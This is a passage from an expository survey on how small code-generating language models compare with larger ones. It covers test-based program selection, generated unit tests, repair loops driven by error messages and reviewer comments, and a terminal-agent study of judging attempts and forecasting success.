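Stroebl and colleagues kept the tests fixed, but other researchers have tried to get around the limit by checking programs more thoroughly. S\*, the method from Li and colleagues, is meant to improve on a random choice among the programs that pass. Once the model has written and revised its 16 programs, the selection has five steps:

1. A language model writes a set of inputs for the problem.
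2. The computer runs every program on these inputs and groups together the programs that give the same outputs.
3. For each pair of groups, the language model reads one program from each and writes new inputs on which the two should behave differently.
4. The computer runs both programs on the new inputs. The language model reads the outputs and decides which program is better, and that program's group gets a point.
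5. The user submits a random program from the group with the most points.

Suppose one group of leap-year functions returns True for 1900 and another returns False. To write an ordinary test, the model would have to work out the right answer in advance, which is difficult for complicated problems. With S\*, it only has to choose between two answers it can see, though it still has to think of trying a century year and know that 1900 was not a leap year.

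On LiveCodeBench, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B with S\* beat a single attempt by the 32B version by 7 points, according to the scores in Li and colleagues' results table. Their text gives the lead as 10.7 points in one place and 10.1 in another. For that result, GPT-4o-mini selected from the 7B model's attempts. When the 7B model selected for itself, it scored 52.8%, a lead of 5.4 points. The 32B model scored 69.7% when it selected for itself.

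LiveCodeBench's hidden tests also accept some wrong programs. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) cites a false-positive rate of 6.5% from a sample of 101. If weaker models produce more false positives here too, the 7B model's true lead is somewhat smaller than 7 points.

Most of the 7B model's gain probably came from making several attempts and from filtering and revising them with the public tests, and the specially written inputs may explain only a small part. Li and colleagues compared several ways of selecting a program on a separate set of LiveCodeBench problems, with eight attempts per problem. The 7B model scored 42.3% when the choice was made at random among the programs that passed the public tests, and 44.5% when it was made using the specially written inputs. The same change raised the 32B model's score from 54.6% to 58.3%.

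On the harder CodeContests problems, the 7B model with S\* scored 10.9% and the 32B model scored 10.1% with a single attempt, a difference of one or two problems out of 165. With S\*, the 32B model scored 21.8%.

Li and colleagues also calculated that oracle selection would have raised the 7B model's score on CodeContests to only 12.1%, but the 32B model's to 29.7%. Better tests would do little for the small model here, because it seldom writes a correct program to select.

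### A hundred tests instead of one

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling*, tried to make up for unreliable tests by using more of them. For each problem, one model writes 100 programs and another writes 100 unit tests, each with its own inputs and expected outputs. Every program runs against every test, and the one that passes the most tests becomes the answer. A correct program may fail a test whose expected output is wrong, but that failure alone does not eliminate it.

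They trained an 8-billion-parameter model, CodeRM-8B, to write the tests. The training data came from programming problems with known solutions:

1. Llama 3.1 70B wrote tests for each problem, and the researchers ran them on the known solution.
2. If the solution failed a test, the test was wrong, so the 70B model received the result and corrected the expected output.
3. A weaker model wrote incorrect programs, and the researchers discarded tests that failed to reject them.
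4. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to write tests like the ones that remained.

The table shows how Llama 3 models did with and without CodeRM-8B, as percentages of problems solved.

| | 8B, one attempt | 8B with CodeRM-8B | 70B, one attempt | 70B with CodeRM-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 53.6 | 72.0 | 73.7 | 78.7 |
| MBPP+ | 49.2 | 66.7 | 69.3 | 72.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 12.0 | 15.2 | 25.3 | 27.7 |

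The 8B model scored lower on all three benchmarks than the 70B model did with a single attempt. It closed about nine-tenths of the gap on the two easier ones but only a quarter of it on LiveCodeBench. It also used far more computation. Writing 100 programs and 100 tests with 8B models takes about 23 times as much as writing one program with a 70B model, if all outputs are equally long.

The 70B model gained from the tests too, by 2 to 5 points. It gained less than the 8B model on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, where it had less room to improve.

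A hundred tests still let many wrong programs through. Ma and colleagues measured this on HumanEval+ with programs by Llama 3.1 8B, and counted a program as accepted if no other program for the same problem passed more tests. With tests from a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to write them, about 16% of the accepted programs were wrong. The figure was 20% with tests from the original model and 17% with tests from Llama 3.1 70B. After training, the small model wrote tests about as well as a model nearly nine times its size, although it learned from tests that the larger model had written.

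Ma and colleagues also tried writing more tests for harder problems. They used a small classifier to predict each problem's difficulty and a simple procedure to divide the available tests accordingly. With the same total compute, this improved scores by at most about half a point.

### Mistakes that generated tests share

Adding tests helps only if they do not all contain the same mistake. Xu and colleagues worked out how reliable it is to choose the program that passes the most tests. If there are N programs, at least one of them correct, and K tests, the chance of choosing a wrong program is at most

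$$(N-1)\,e^{-K(\delta-\alpha)^2/2}$$

α is the chance that a test contradicts the correct solution. δ is the chance that a test is right and catches the wrong program that is hardest to catch. If there are 16 programs to choose from and δ is larger than α by 0.3, the chance of choosing a wrong one is at most 17% with 100 tests and 0.2% with 200.

This guarantee holds only if the tests are independent and δ is larger than α. If a model treats every fourth year as a leap year, many of the tests it writes will expect True for 1900. The correct function will fail these tests, and generating another hundred with the same model will not help.

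Mistakes in generated tests are common. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) measured how often generated tests check for behaviour that the model made up. For four models, including Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, the rate was between 14% and 22%. The rate was not much lower when the model worked from the code than when it worked from a description.

More recent models still make such mistakes. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) reports that 13.4% of the tests written by GPT-5.4 failed, compared with 17.5% for Gemma-4-31B, an open model with 31 billion parameters. Some of these tests did not compile or run, and others expected the wrong output.

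A few tests from a problem's author can help more than many generated ones. Xu and colleagues had a 7B model write 32 programs for each LiveCodeBench problem. Using the model's own tests to choose among them raised its score from 28.6% to 43.0%. Using the problems' public tests instead raised it to 46.0%, and using both raised it to 46.2%. After the researchers trained the model to write programs and tests, it scored 48.8% with its own tests and 54.8% with both kinds.

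Training a small model to write tests can also put it ahead of a larger one. On TACO, Xu and colleagues' trained 1.5B model scored higher than a 14B model without the extra training when each used its own tests to choose among its own programs. Tests from the trained 7B model also helped select better programs from those written by stronger models, so a large model can benefit from a small model's tests.

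A system can also compare programs without written expected outputs. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) groups logically equivalent programs and uses the groups to choose an answer. With five attempts per problem on HumanEval+, this raised the score of Microsoft's 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini from 65.6% to 75.0%. CodeT, which uses generated tests, reached 71.5%.

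The 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-reasoning scored 82.9% with one attempt and 88.4% with the new method. Even perfect selection among its five attempts would have raised Phi-4-mini only to 82.3%, so better selection could not have put it ahead. The larger model also had extra training in reasoning, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

### Imperfect tests and equal budgets

Iyengar compared small and large models at equal budgets, using the public tests that come with CodeContests problems. He ran 80,403 programs by Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and Gemma 7B against these tests and used the full set of tests to decide which were correct. On most problems, no wrong programs passed the public tests, but on a few problems many did.

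He then looked for the best way to divide a fixed budget among the three models. One attempt by the 70B model cost as much as 10.7 attempts by the 8B model. Across a range of budgets, spending everything on the 70B model scored less than one point below the best division, which he could identify only afterwards. The difference had little room to be larger, because even the best division solved only about 16% of the problems at the largest budget.

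## Repairing code from error messages and reviews

When a program fails a test, a model can start again or try to fix its code using the test result. An error message contains information about the mistake, so repair looks more efficient than starting again. However, small models fix crashes much more often than wrong answers, and their biggest gains come when a stronger model explains what to change.

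### One program through the loop

Suppose a small model has to write a function that returns the median of a list. The median is the middle value, or the average of the two middle values if the list has an even length. The model writes this:

```
def median(values):
    ordered = sorted(values)
    return ordered[math.floor(len(ordered) / 2)]
```

The harness runs the program on a first test, `median([3, 1, 2]) == 2`. The program crashes, and Python prints a traceback, which lists the lines that were running at the time and the type of error:

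```
File "solution.py", line 3, in median
NameError: name 'math' is not defined
```

The harness then sends the model the task, the program and the traceback, with an instruction to correct the program. The model adds `import math` at the top. This repair is easy because the traceback shows both the missing item and the line.

The new program passes the first test but fails a second one, `median([4, 1, 3, 2]) == 2.5`, because it returns 3. This time Python reports an `AssertionError`, which means a condition in the test was false. The message shows that the answer is wrong but not why. To repair the program, the model has to identify the missing rule for lists of even length, which it may overlook again for the same reason as before.

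### Crashes and wrong answers

In *Feedback Over Form*, McAndrews (2026) ran loops like this on a laptop, using models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. Llama 3.2 3B, a general-purpose model from Meta, solved 46.7% of HumanEval with one attempt and 57.3% with up to three rounds of repair. On MBPP, its score rose from 59.9% to 67.0%. Each figure is an average of five runs.

McAndrews also counted how often repair succeeded for each type of error. The ranges cover several combinations of models, and the figures for syntax errors come from only a few cases.

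| Type of error | Meaning | Repaired on HumanEval (%) | Repaired on MBPP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NameError | The program uses a name it never defined | 50–67 | 25–55 |
| SyntaxError | The text is not valid Python | 100 | 40 |
| TypeError | An operation receives the wrong kind of value | 33–67 | 22–67 |
| AssertionError | The program runs but gives a wrong answer | 4–24 | 7–35 |

Even an explicit error message did not always help. On two HumanEval problems, every model kept using the same undefined name, although the name appeared in the traceback each time.

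The choice of model mattered more than the loop. Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, the same size as the Llama model but specialised in code, solved 81.5% of HumanEval without a loop and 85.1% with one. On MBPP it scored 69.2% without a loop, about two points more than Llama with one, which was a smaller lead than on HumanEval.

Within the loop, the model that repaired the code mattered more than the one that wrote the first draft. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote the programs and Llama 3B repaired them, the pair solved 57.1% of HumanEval, about the same as Llama 3B doing both jobs. McAndrews also ran an evolutionary search over models, prompts and the number of repair stages, which mostly produced the simple loop again. The best arrangement it found had a model analyse the error before the repair and scored 59.9%, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

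Larger models seem better at repairing wrong answers. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) tested seven models, the smallest with 8 billion parameters, which repaired about 45% of assertion errors and 77% of name errors. McAndrews used different prompts and models, so size may explain only part of the difference between the two studies' results.

Arimbur's results also allow a direct comparison between a small model and a large one. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B each had one attempt and up to four rounds of repair, with these success rates in per cent:

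| | 8B, first attempt | 8B with repair | 70B, first attempt | 70B with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 67.1 | 76.8 | 82.9 | 93.3 |
| MBPP | 55.6 | 71.6 | 67.7 | 90.7 |

On MBPP, the 8B model with repair beat the 70B model's first attempt by about four points. It stopped as soon as a program passed, so it wrote an average of only 2.4 programs per problem. If all the programs were equally long, writing them took about a quarter as much computation as one attempt by the 70B model, not counting the computation for reading error messages.

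The same loop helped the 70B model even more, and its lead over the 8B model on MBPP grew from 12 points to 19. On HumanEval, the 8B model with repair still scored lower than the 70B model did on its first attempt.

Some of the gain on MBPP, a set of beginner exercises, may come from models learning what an exercise requires rather than from fixing bugs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 63.8% to 93.8%, the largest gain of any model. Many of MBPP's one-sentence descriptions omit details, such as the order of the values a function should return, and a failed test can reveal them.

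### What a strict compiler catches

Python reports most mistakes only when it runs the faulty line, so a missing import can go unnoticed until a test runs the code that needs it. Languages such as C, C++ and Rust use a compiler, which translates and checks the whole program before it runs.

Rust's compiler is unusually strict. *AdaTrans* (2026), which describes a system that translates C programs into Rust, gives the example of error E0597, "`local_vec` does not live long enough", which means the program has kept a reference to a list that no longer exists in memory. A C compiler will often accept the same kind of mistake, and the program may then crash or return wrong results on some inputs. The Rust compiler's message gives the model the name of the variable at fault before anyone has written a test.

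In *PROBE*, Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) measured how much error messages help models repair code. They gave six models 1,651 programming-contest problems in five languages and allowed two rounds of repair. On average, pass@1 rose by 5 points, mostly because fewer programs failed to compile. The gain was largest in Rust, at 6 points, compared with 4 in Python and Java.

Nogueira and colleagues attribute Rust's larger gain to its compiler's detailed messages and to the models making more compilation errors in Rust to begin with. Their figures fit the second reason better. Averaged over the six models, about 23% of Rust programs failed to compile at first, and feedback lowered this by 8 points, or about a third. In C++, about 12% failed at first, and feedback lowered this by 5 points, or about two-fifths. The models were therefore no better at acting on Rust's messages than on those for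 C++.

Small models have the most to gain from compiler feedback because they write more code that does not compile. In Rust, 31% of Qwen2.5-Coder 7B's programs failed to compile, compared with 6% of those by OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. But across all five languages, both models gained 4 points from feedback, so the gap between them did not close. Some of the repaired Rust programs compiled but gave wrong answers.

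The experiment provides little evidence about how well models repair wrong answers. The model received the error message when a program crashed or did not compile, but when a program gave a wrong answer, the model was told only that it had failed the tests, without being shown the input or the expected output.

Compiler messages can also be too terse for a model to use. The system in *AdaTrans* looks up each error code, then adds a suitable repair instruction and passages from Rust's official documentation.

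### Knowing when to stop

McAndrews's loop stopped as soon as a program passed, a rule called early stopping. To measure its effect, McAndrews also ran the loop without early stopping, so the model had to revise every program in every round, including correct ones.

Without early stopping, each round of revision broke more programs than it fixed. In one run, Llama 3B solved 76 of the 164 HumanEval problems on its first attempt, and the forced revisions then broke 33 of those 76 programs. The net loss was seven programs in the first round, nine in the second and thirteen in the third. With early stopping, the number of solved problems rose from 76 to 93. Forced revisions broke a smaller share of Qwen2.5-Coder 3B's correct programs, but still broke 19 of 132.

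McAndrews used the benchmark's own scoring tests to tell when a program was correct and stop early. This has a large effect on the result, because the 57.3% counts a problem as solved if any of up to four programs passes those tests, while the 46.7% is the success rate of a single attempt. The tracebacks can also reveal the inputs and expected outputs of the tests that decide the score.

A programmer would rarely have such complete tests, so the loop could stop at a wrong program. With no tests, the programmer would not know when to stop, and further rounds could break a correct program.

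Llama lost to Qwen2.5-Coder by 24 points on HumanEval even though Llama had the scoring tests and Qwen2.5-Coder had a single attempt without them, which makes the comparison more convincing. But using the scoring tests also makes the gain from repair hard to judge, because some or all of it could have come from the three extra attempts rather than the error messages.

### Repairing a program or starting again

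To separate the two effects, an experiment has to compare repair with an equal number of fresh attempts. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) did this with Code Llama 13B, GPT-3.5 and the stronger GPT-4, counting each draft and each repair as one program. For example, it compared ten drafts with one repair each to 20 fresh attempts.

With that split, GPT-4 solved about 5% more APPS problems than it did with fresh attempts. When it wrote two drafts and repaired each ten times, it solved about 3% fewer than with 22 fresh attempts. Writing more drafts makes it more likely that at least one is close to correct, whereas ten repairs of a bad draft tend to be wasted.

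The weaker models gained less on hard problems. Code Llama's repairs beat fresh attempts by up to 10% on HumanEval, but on APPS both Code Llama and GPT-3.5 mostly did no better with repair than with fresh attempts, and sometimes did worse.

Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, designed a newer version of this experiment along the lines of a drug trial with a placebo. Three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder attempted the 378 problems in MBPP+. When a first attempt failed, the model had up to eight more tries, under one of four conditions:

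- a fresh attempt, in which the model received only the original task,
- a placebo, in which it also saw its failed program and a notice that the program was wrong,
- test feedback, in which it saw the failed program, the failing input, and the expected and actual outputs, and
- reflection, in which it received the same test feedback and had to explain the failure before rewriting the program.

The success rates, in per cent, were:

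| | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt only | 56.6 | 59.8 | 70.9 |
| Fresh attempts | 74.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| Placebo | 68.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
| Test feedback | 68.8 | 73.5 | 81.0 |
| Reflection | 68.8 | 74.3 | 82.8 |

Test feedback seems to have raised the 1.5B model's score by 12 points compared with the first attempt alone, but it lowered the score by 6 points compared with fresh attempts. At 7B, the differences between the four conditions were not statistically significant. Test feedback was not significantly better than the placebo at any size, so the details of the failed test made no detectable difference.

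Verma's explanation is anchoring. A model that sees its failed program tends to make small edits to it, even when the whole approach is wrong. Between 33% and 68% of retries were nearly identical to the failed program, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh attempts. Reflection reduced the copying somewhat, but the 1.5B model wrote more than five times as many tokens as with fresh attempts.

Long prompts could also have confused the small models, so Verma tested this by adding solved examples from other tasks. The examples made no significant difference, which suggests that the harm came from the model's own failed program. DeepSeek-Coder, a second family of models, showed the same effect. Its 1.3B version, the weakest model in the study, scored 11 points lower with test feedback than with fresh attempts. Anchoring harms a stronger model less because its failed programs are usually closer to correct.

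*Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), another placebo-controlled study of small models, argues that feedback should help because it adds outside evidence about a program, not because the model sees its own output again. Verma's results support only the second point. Seeing the failed program did harm, and the outside evidence did not measurably help.

The fresh attempts provide the relevant comparison between small and large models. When the 1.5B model could keep trying, it scored four points higher than the 7B model's first attempt, but seven points lower than the 7B model when that model could also keep trying. As in McAndrews's experiment, the tests used for scoring were also used to determine when a model stopped trying.

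These results apply to short functions, which a model can rewrite from scratch with little computation. In a large project, starting over would discard a lot of correct work along with the mistake, so repair may be the better choice. Verma did not test large projects.

### Comments from a stronger model

A test result shows that something is wrong, while a reviewer can also explain what to change. *ConvCodeWorld* (Han, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of feedback on 1,140 Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. It gave models up to ten rounds of feedback and counted a task as solved if any round produced a correct program.

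The models always received compiler messages. The nine feedback combinations varied the test results (none, the first three tests or all tests) and the comments (none, novice-style or expert-style). GPT-4o wrote all the comments. Its novice comments rephrased the error messages and sometimes guessed at a cause. For the expert comments, it compared the program with a correct reference solution and described the changes needed.

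The table gives the percentage of tasks solved by three small models and two stronger ones under the most informative combinations.

| Feedback | Code Llama 7B | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first attempt) | 21.8 | 35.2 | 31.4 | 45.4 | 46.0 |
| First three tests | 22.9 | 37.7 | 38.4 | 56.2 | 60.3 |
| All tests | 23.0 | 37.5 | 40.0 | 64.8 | 70.5 |
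| All tests and novice comments | 30.5 | 48.2 | 51.8 | 70.8 | 72.5 |
| Expert comments, no tests | 61.7 | 82.8 | 80.9 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| Expert comments and all tests | 55.2 | 83.1 | 83.7 | 91.8 | 92.5 |

Compiler messages alone raised no model's score by more than half a point, since Python checks for little besides syntax errors before running code. Test results helped the strong models far more than the small ones. GPT-4 gained 24 points from seeing all the test results, while Code Llama 7B gained 1. Novice comments partly offset this difference, adding 12 points for Llama 8B and only 2 for GPT-4, which apparently could already work out what the test results meant.

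Small models given comments often beat the first attempts of much stronger models. Given all the test results and novice comments, Llama 8B solved 51.8% of the tasks, while GPT-4o solved 50.8% on its first attempt. Given expert comments, even Code Llama 7B beat the first attempt of every model in the study.

When given the same feedback, GPT-4 stayed ahead of all three small models, but expert comments narrowed the gap. With those comments and all the test results, Llama 8B was 9 points behind GPT-4, down from 15 on the first attempt. When DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B and GPT-4o both received expert comments without test results, DeepSeek-Coder scored slightly higher, 82.8% to 82.3%. The difference was about six tasks, and GPT-4o generally needed fewer rounds.

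Extra feedback sometimes made results worse. Qwen1.5 32B, an older general-purpose model, solved 75.9% of the tasks with expert comments alone but only 57.1% when it also received all the test results. Han and colleagues suggest that weaker models have trouble using several kinds of feedback at once.

A weakness of the wins with expert comments is that the reviewer, GPT-4o, had seen the reference solution. Han and colleagues checked whether it was simply passing the solution on, and found that only 2.5% of its comments mentioned it. When they gave GPT-4 the solution itself, it solved 97.9% of the tasks after one round, compared with 70.0% with expert comments.

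The comments did not usually contain the whole answer, but they could still reveal the difficult part. For the median function, a reviewer could write "average the two middle values when the list has an even length". This comment quotes no code and does not mention a reference solution, but it leaves the small model little to work out. Some of the small model's success is therefore due to the reviewer and whoever wrote the reference solution.

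The reference solution may have mattered more than the reviewer's ability. GPT-4o solved 65.8% of tasks after one round when Llama 3.1 70B wrote the expert comments, compared with 64.2% when GPT-4o wrote them. In ordinary work, there is no reference solution to give the reviewer.

### Reviewers who have not seen the answer

Olausson and colleagues tested a more realistic kind of review. One model explained why a program had failed, and another rewrote it. The reviewing model received the task, the program and the error message, but no reference solution.

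On both HumanEval and APPS, Code Llama did better when a stronger model explained its errors than when it explained them itself. Repair with the stronger model's explanations also beat making the same number of fresh attempts, however many were allowed. GPT-4's explanations helped GPT-3.5 in the same way on APPS. This suggests that the weaker models could often repair code once they knew what was wrong, and that finding the fault was harder than fixing it.

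This comparison measures the budget in number of programs, so it leaves out the cost of the explanations. Someone who pays for GPT-4 to diagnose a small model's failures could pay for it to write the program instead. Using both models saves money only if the small model rarely fails or an explanation costs much less than a program.

Olausson and colleagues also asked 16 people to review 40 GPT-4 programs that had failed their tests, with two people commenting on each program. GPT-4 then tried to repair the programs using either these comments or its own. The repairs passed all the tests 33.3% of the time with its own comments and 52.6% of the time with the human comments. On the competition problems, human comments raised the success rate from 3.7% to 14.7%.

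The human reviewers were right more often. Olausson and colleagues judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 comments clearly inaccurate, but only 7 of the 80 human ones. They also found that the human reviewers were somewhat more likely to suggest a different overall approach and sometimes said they were unsure, which GPT-4 never did. The researchers did not record how long each review took, so writing the comments may have taken the reviewers as long as fixing the programs would have.

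## A nine-billion-parameter agent on terminal tasks: finding a solution and recognising it

A small model working at a command line can often complete a task given enough attempts, but it is much worse at recognising which attempt succeeded. Suvarna and colleagues measured these two abilities separately, and also tested whether a model can predict its success before it starts. They compared GLM-5.2 with two 9-billion-parameter models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, which is Qwen3.5-9B with further training on terminal tasks.

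All three models mostly failed in the same ways. GPT-5 read a sample of the failed attempts, and the most common faults were repeating earlier steps unchanged, not following part of the instructions, and not checking the result thoroughly enough. The small models had each of these faults more often than GLM-5.2 did.

### Thirty-two attempts at every task

Each model made 32 attempts at every task in TBLite and Terminal-Bench 2.1, with the same harness and a fresh environment each time. The table shows success rates in per cent, and the column for 32 attempts uses oracle selection.

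| | TBLite, 1 attempt | TBLite, 32 attempts | Terminal-Bench 2.1, 1 attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0 | 85.0 | 21.6 |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1 | 84.0 | 31.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8 | 92.0 | 62.3 |

On TBLite, extra attempts narrowed the gap between Tmax-9B and GLM-5.2 from about 18 points to 8. On the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, Tmax-9B scored only 61.8% with 32 attempts, about the same as GLM-5.2 scored with one (62.3%).

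This near-tie depends on the harness. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran the same benchmark with the Terminus-2 harness in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*. GLM-5.2 solved 78.7% of the tasks with one attempt. Qwen3.5-9B gained much less from the change of set-up and scored 26.6%.

Tmax-9B's further training raised its single-attempt score on TBLite by 13 points, but its coverage was no higher than Qwen3.5-9B's. On these easier tasks, the training seems mainly to have made the model more reliable at solving tasks it could already solve occasionally. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the training also raised coverage, from 56.2% to 61.8%.

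### Choosing among the attempts

To measure recognition, Suvarna and colleagues had each of the three models judge the 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each task. For each attempt, the judge was given the task and a transcript of the agent's commands and their output, but not its private reasoning. The judge wrote a short analysis and gave a score between 0 and 1. The researchers prompted it to ignore the agent's claims of success and look for evidence in the transcript. The highest-scoring attempt became the answer, with ties broken at random.

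| Who chose | TBLite (%) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 42.0 | 21.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.2 | 35.8 |
| Tmax-9B | 55.4 | 37.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 64.6 | 44.0 |
| Oracle selection | 85.0 | 56.2 |

Every judge did better than a random choice, but the small judges recovered less than a third of the possible gain on TBLite, and GLM-5.2 recovered about half. When Qwen3.5-9B chose among its own 32 attempts, it scored 54.2%, slightly below Tmax-9B's score with one attempt.

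Even when GLM-5.2 chose among Qwen3.5-9B's attempts, the smaller model scored 8 points lower than a single attempt by GLM-5.2 on TBLite and 18 points lower on Terminal-Bench 2.1. To make that choice on TBLite, GLM-5.2 has to read 32 transcripts of up to 48,000 tokens each, which probably takes more computation than attempting the task itself.

The Terminal-Bench task `mlflow-register` involves MLflow, a program for tracking machine-learning models. Qwen3.5-9B completed it in one of 32 attempts. When judging those attempts, it rated 31 of them as successes and picked the successful one 3% of the time, no better than chance. GLM-5.2 read the same transcripts and picked the successful attempt every time. But GLM-5.2 also completed the task in 29 of its 32 attempts, so a user with access to it had little need for the small model's work.

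The result changes somewhat when the attempts are better. Suvarna and colleagues repeated the experiment with attempts by the other two models and reported how much of the possible gain each judge recovered. Those shares imply that GLM-5.2 would score about 76% on TBLite when choosing among Tmax-9B's attempts. That is 3 points above GLM-5.2's own single attempt in the main experiment, but below the 79.7% it averaged in the separate set of trials with the same harness. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the combination would score only about 47%.

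When each model chooses among its own 32 TBLite attempts, Tmax-9B reaches about 62% and GLM-5.2 about 87%. This 25-point gap is wider than the 18-point gap between their single attempts. Extra attempts help GLM-5.2 more in practice because it can identify which ones worked.

Some of the small judges' weakness may come from the way they gave scores. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined two attempts at speeding up a database query, only one of which was correct. When a judge rated each attempt from 1 to 5, the two tied in 88 of 100 runs. The researchers then averaged all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each, which eliminated ties. With a 20-step scale, the correct attempt scored higher in 77 of the 100 runs.

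The improvement across Terminal-Bench 2.0 was smaller. Accuracy in distinguishing successful attempts from failed ones rose from 73.1% to 77.5% as the scale became finer. A model that rates 31 of 32 attempts as successes could benefit from finer scores, but Suvarna and colleagues did not try this method on their small judges.

A judge can also help a model that is better than itself at the task, so small models are not the only ones that benefit from a small judge. Kwok and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, to choose among five attempts by GPT-5.5, which raised the score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 83.1% to 86.5%. Oracle selection would have given 92.1%. Tmax-9B could similarly raise GLM-5.2's score on TBLite from 72.8% to about 79% by choosing among GLM-5.2's 32 attempts.

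### Predicting success before starting

A cheap way to combine two models is to give each task to the small one and call the large one only when the small one is likely to fail. This requires predicting those failures well. Suvarna and colleagues gave each model the instructions for a task, without access to the environment, and asked it to estimate its chance of success. They averaged five estimates per task.

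All three models overestimated their success rates. On TBLite, Qwen3.5-9B's estimates averaged about 80%, which was 38 points too high. Tmax-9B's estimates were 22 points too high and GLM-5.2's were 13 points too high. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the models' estimates were lower, but their success rates fell by more, so each model's gap widened by 2 or 3 points.

Qwen3.5-9B's estimates of its chance of success average 80%. If a harness called GLM-5.2 whenever an estimate was below 50%, Qwen3.5-9B would keep most of the tasks, although it fails more than half of them. On another Terminal-Bench task, `token-auth-websocket`, both models estimated an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 completed it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

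The published figures suggest that subtracting the average error from every estimate would not be enough to correct the estimates. These figures include the Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. A lower score is better. On TBLite, Qwen3.5-9B had a Brier score of about 0.40, Tmax-9B about 0.30 and GLM-5.2 about 0.21.

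Lowering all of Qwen3.5-9B's estimates by 38 points would reduce its Brier score by 0.38², or 0.14, to about 0.26. Always answering 42%, the model's average success rate, would score 0.42 × 0.58, or 0.24, so the corrected estimates are no better than giving the same number for every task. For Tmax-9B, corrected estimates and a constant answer would both score about 0.25. GLM-5.2's estimates were not much use either, since always answering 73% would score 0.20.

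Larger models have the same problem with other coding work. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on tasks where they succeeded between 22% and 35% of the time. All three overestimated their success, before starting and when they assessed the finished work. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that reasoning models were no better than other models at predicting their success, or at updating the prediction as a task went on.

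Leaving the decision to the model adds another difficulty. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) studied when models hand over a decision. Qwen3.5-9B was overconfident in most conditions, but larger models in the same family could be more or less overconfident than smaller ones. The models also had different thresholds for acting. One acted when it estimated its chance of being right at just above 53%, while others needed near certainty. A model's threshold had little to do with how accurate it believed itself to be. A harness that sets its own threshold would avoid this variation, but it would still depend on the quality of the models' estimates.

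### Training a small model to judge code

The judges in Suvarna and colleagues' experiment had no special training in judging. Crupi and colleagues, whose trained judge helped a 3-billion-parameter model beat a 32-billion-parameter one, also measured how well judges without this training work on their own. They used Cohen's kappa, which measures how much a judge agrees with the test results beyond chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

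| Judge | Kappa without training | Kappa after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.54 | not trained |

Before training, every small judge was worse than GPT-4.1-mini, a much larger commercial model. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), an earlier study by the same group, similarly found that small models judged code poorly and that even GPT-4-turbo often misjudged it. After training, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model slightly outperformed GPT-4.1-mini, but adding two worked examples to the prompt made almost no difference.

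Training mostly taught the judges to reject wrong programs. Llama 3.2 3B accepted 48% of wrong programs before training and 8% afterwards, although it also rejected more correct ones. That tradeoff is worthwhile when the judge has ten programs to choose from, because it needs to find only one that works. But when Crupi and colleagues examined 223 wrong programs that their best judge had accepted, they found that 60% had errors in the algorithm itself.

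A trained judge's confidence was also informative, unlike the forecasts on terminal tasks. When Llama 3.2 3B's confidence was at least 90%, its verdicts were right for more than 80% of the programs it labelled correct and about 90% of those it labelled wrong. Its confidence was below 90% for a quarter of the programs. A harness could send those to a larger model, basing that decision on a judgement of finished code instead of a forecast.

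These results may not carry over to terminal tasks. The judges read single Java functions, which are far shorter than a transcript of an agent's work. The test problems were new to the judges, but they came from the same benchmarks as the training problems, and the same five models wrote the programs in both sets.

*SWE-Critix* (2026) comes closer to the terminal setting. Its developers trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model from the Qwen3 family to judge transcripts of coding agents. The model's accuracy at telling successes from failures rose from 57% to 78% on transcripts it had not seen in training. This is evidence that training also helps with long transcripts, although the model is too large to meet Suvarna and colleagues' definition of small.

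There are ways to get a better small judge without special training. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had models compare a correct and an incorrect answer to a programming problem without running any code. Qwen3-8B, a general model that reasons at length before it answers, beat specially trained judges with up to 70 billion parameters. Comparing two answers side by side also worked better than scoring each one separately, which is the method the terminal judges used. However, swapping the order of the two answers could substantially change a judge's accuracy.

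### Judges and agents that can run code

A transcript may not contain the evidence a judge needs. If an agent never tested its program on an empty file, the transcript won't show that the program crashes on one, but a judge with a terminal could run that test.

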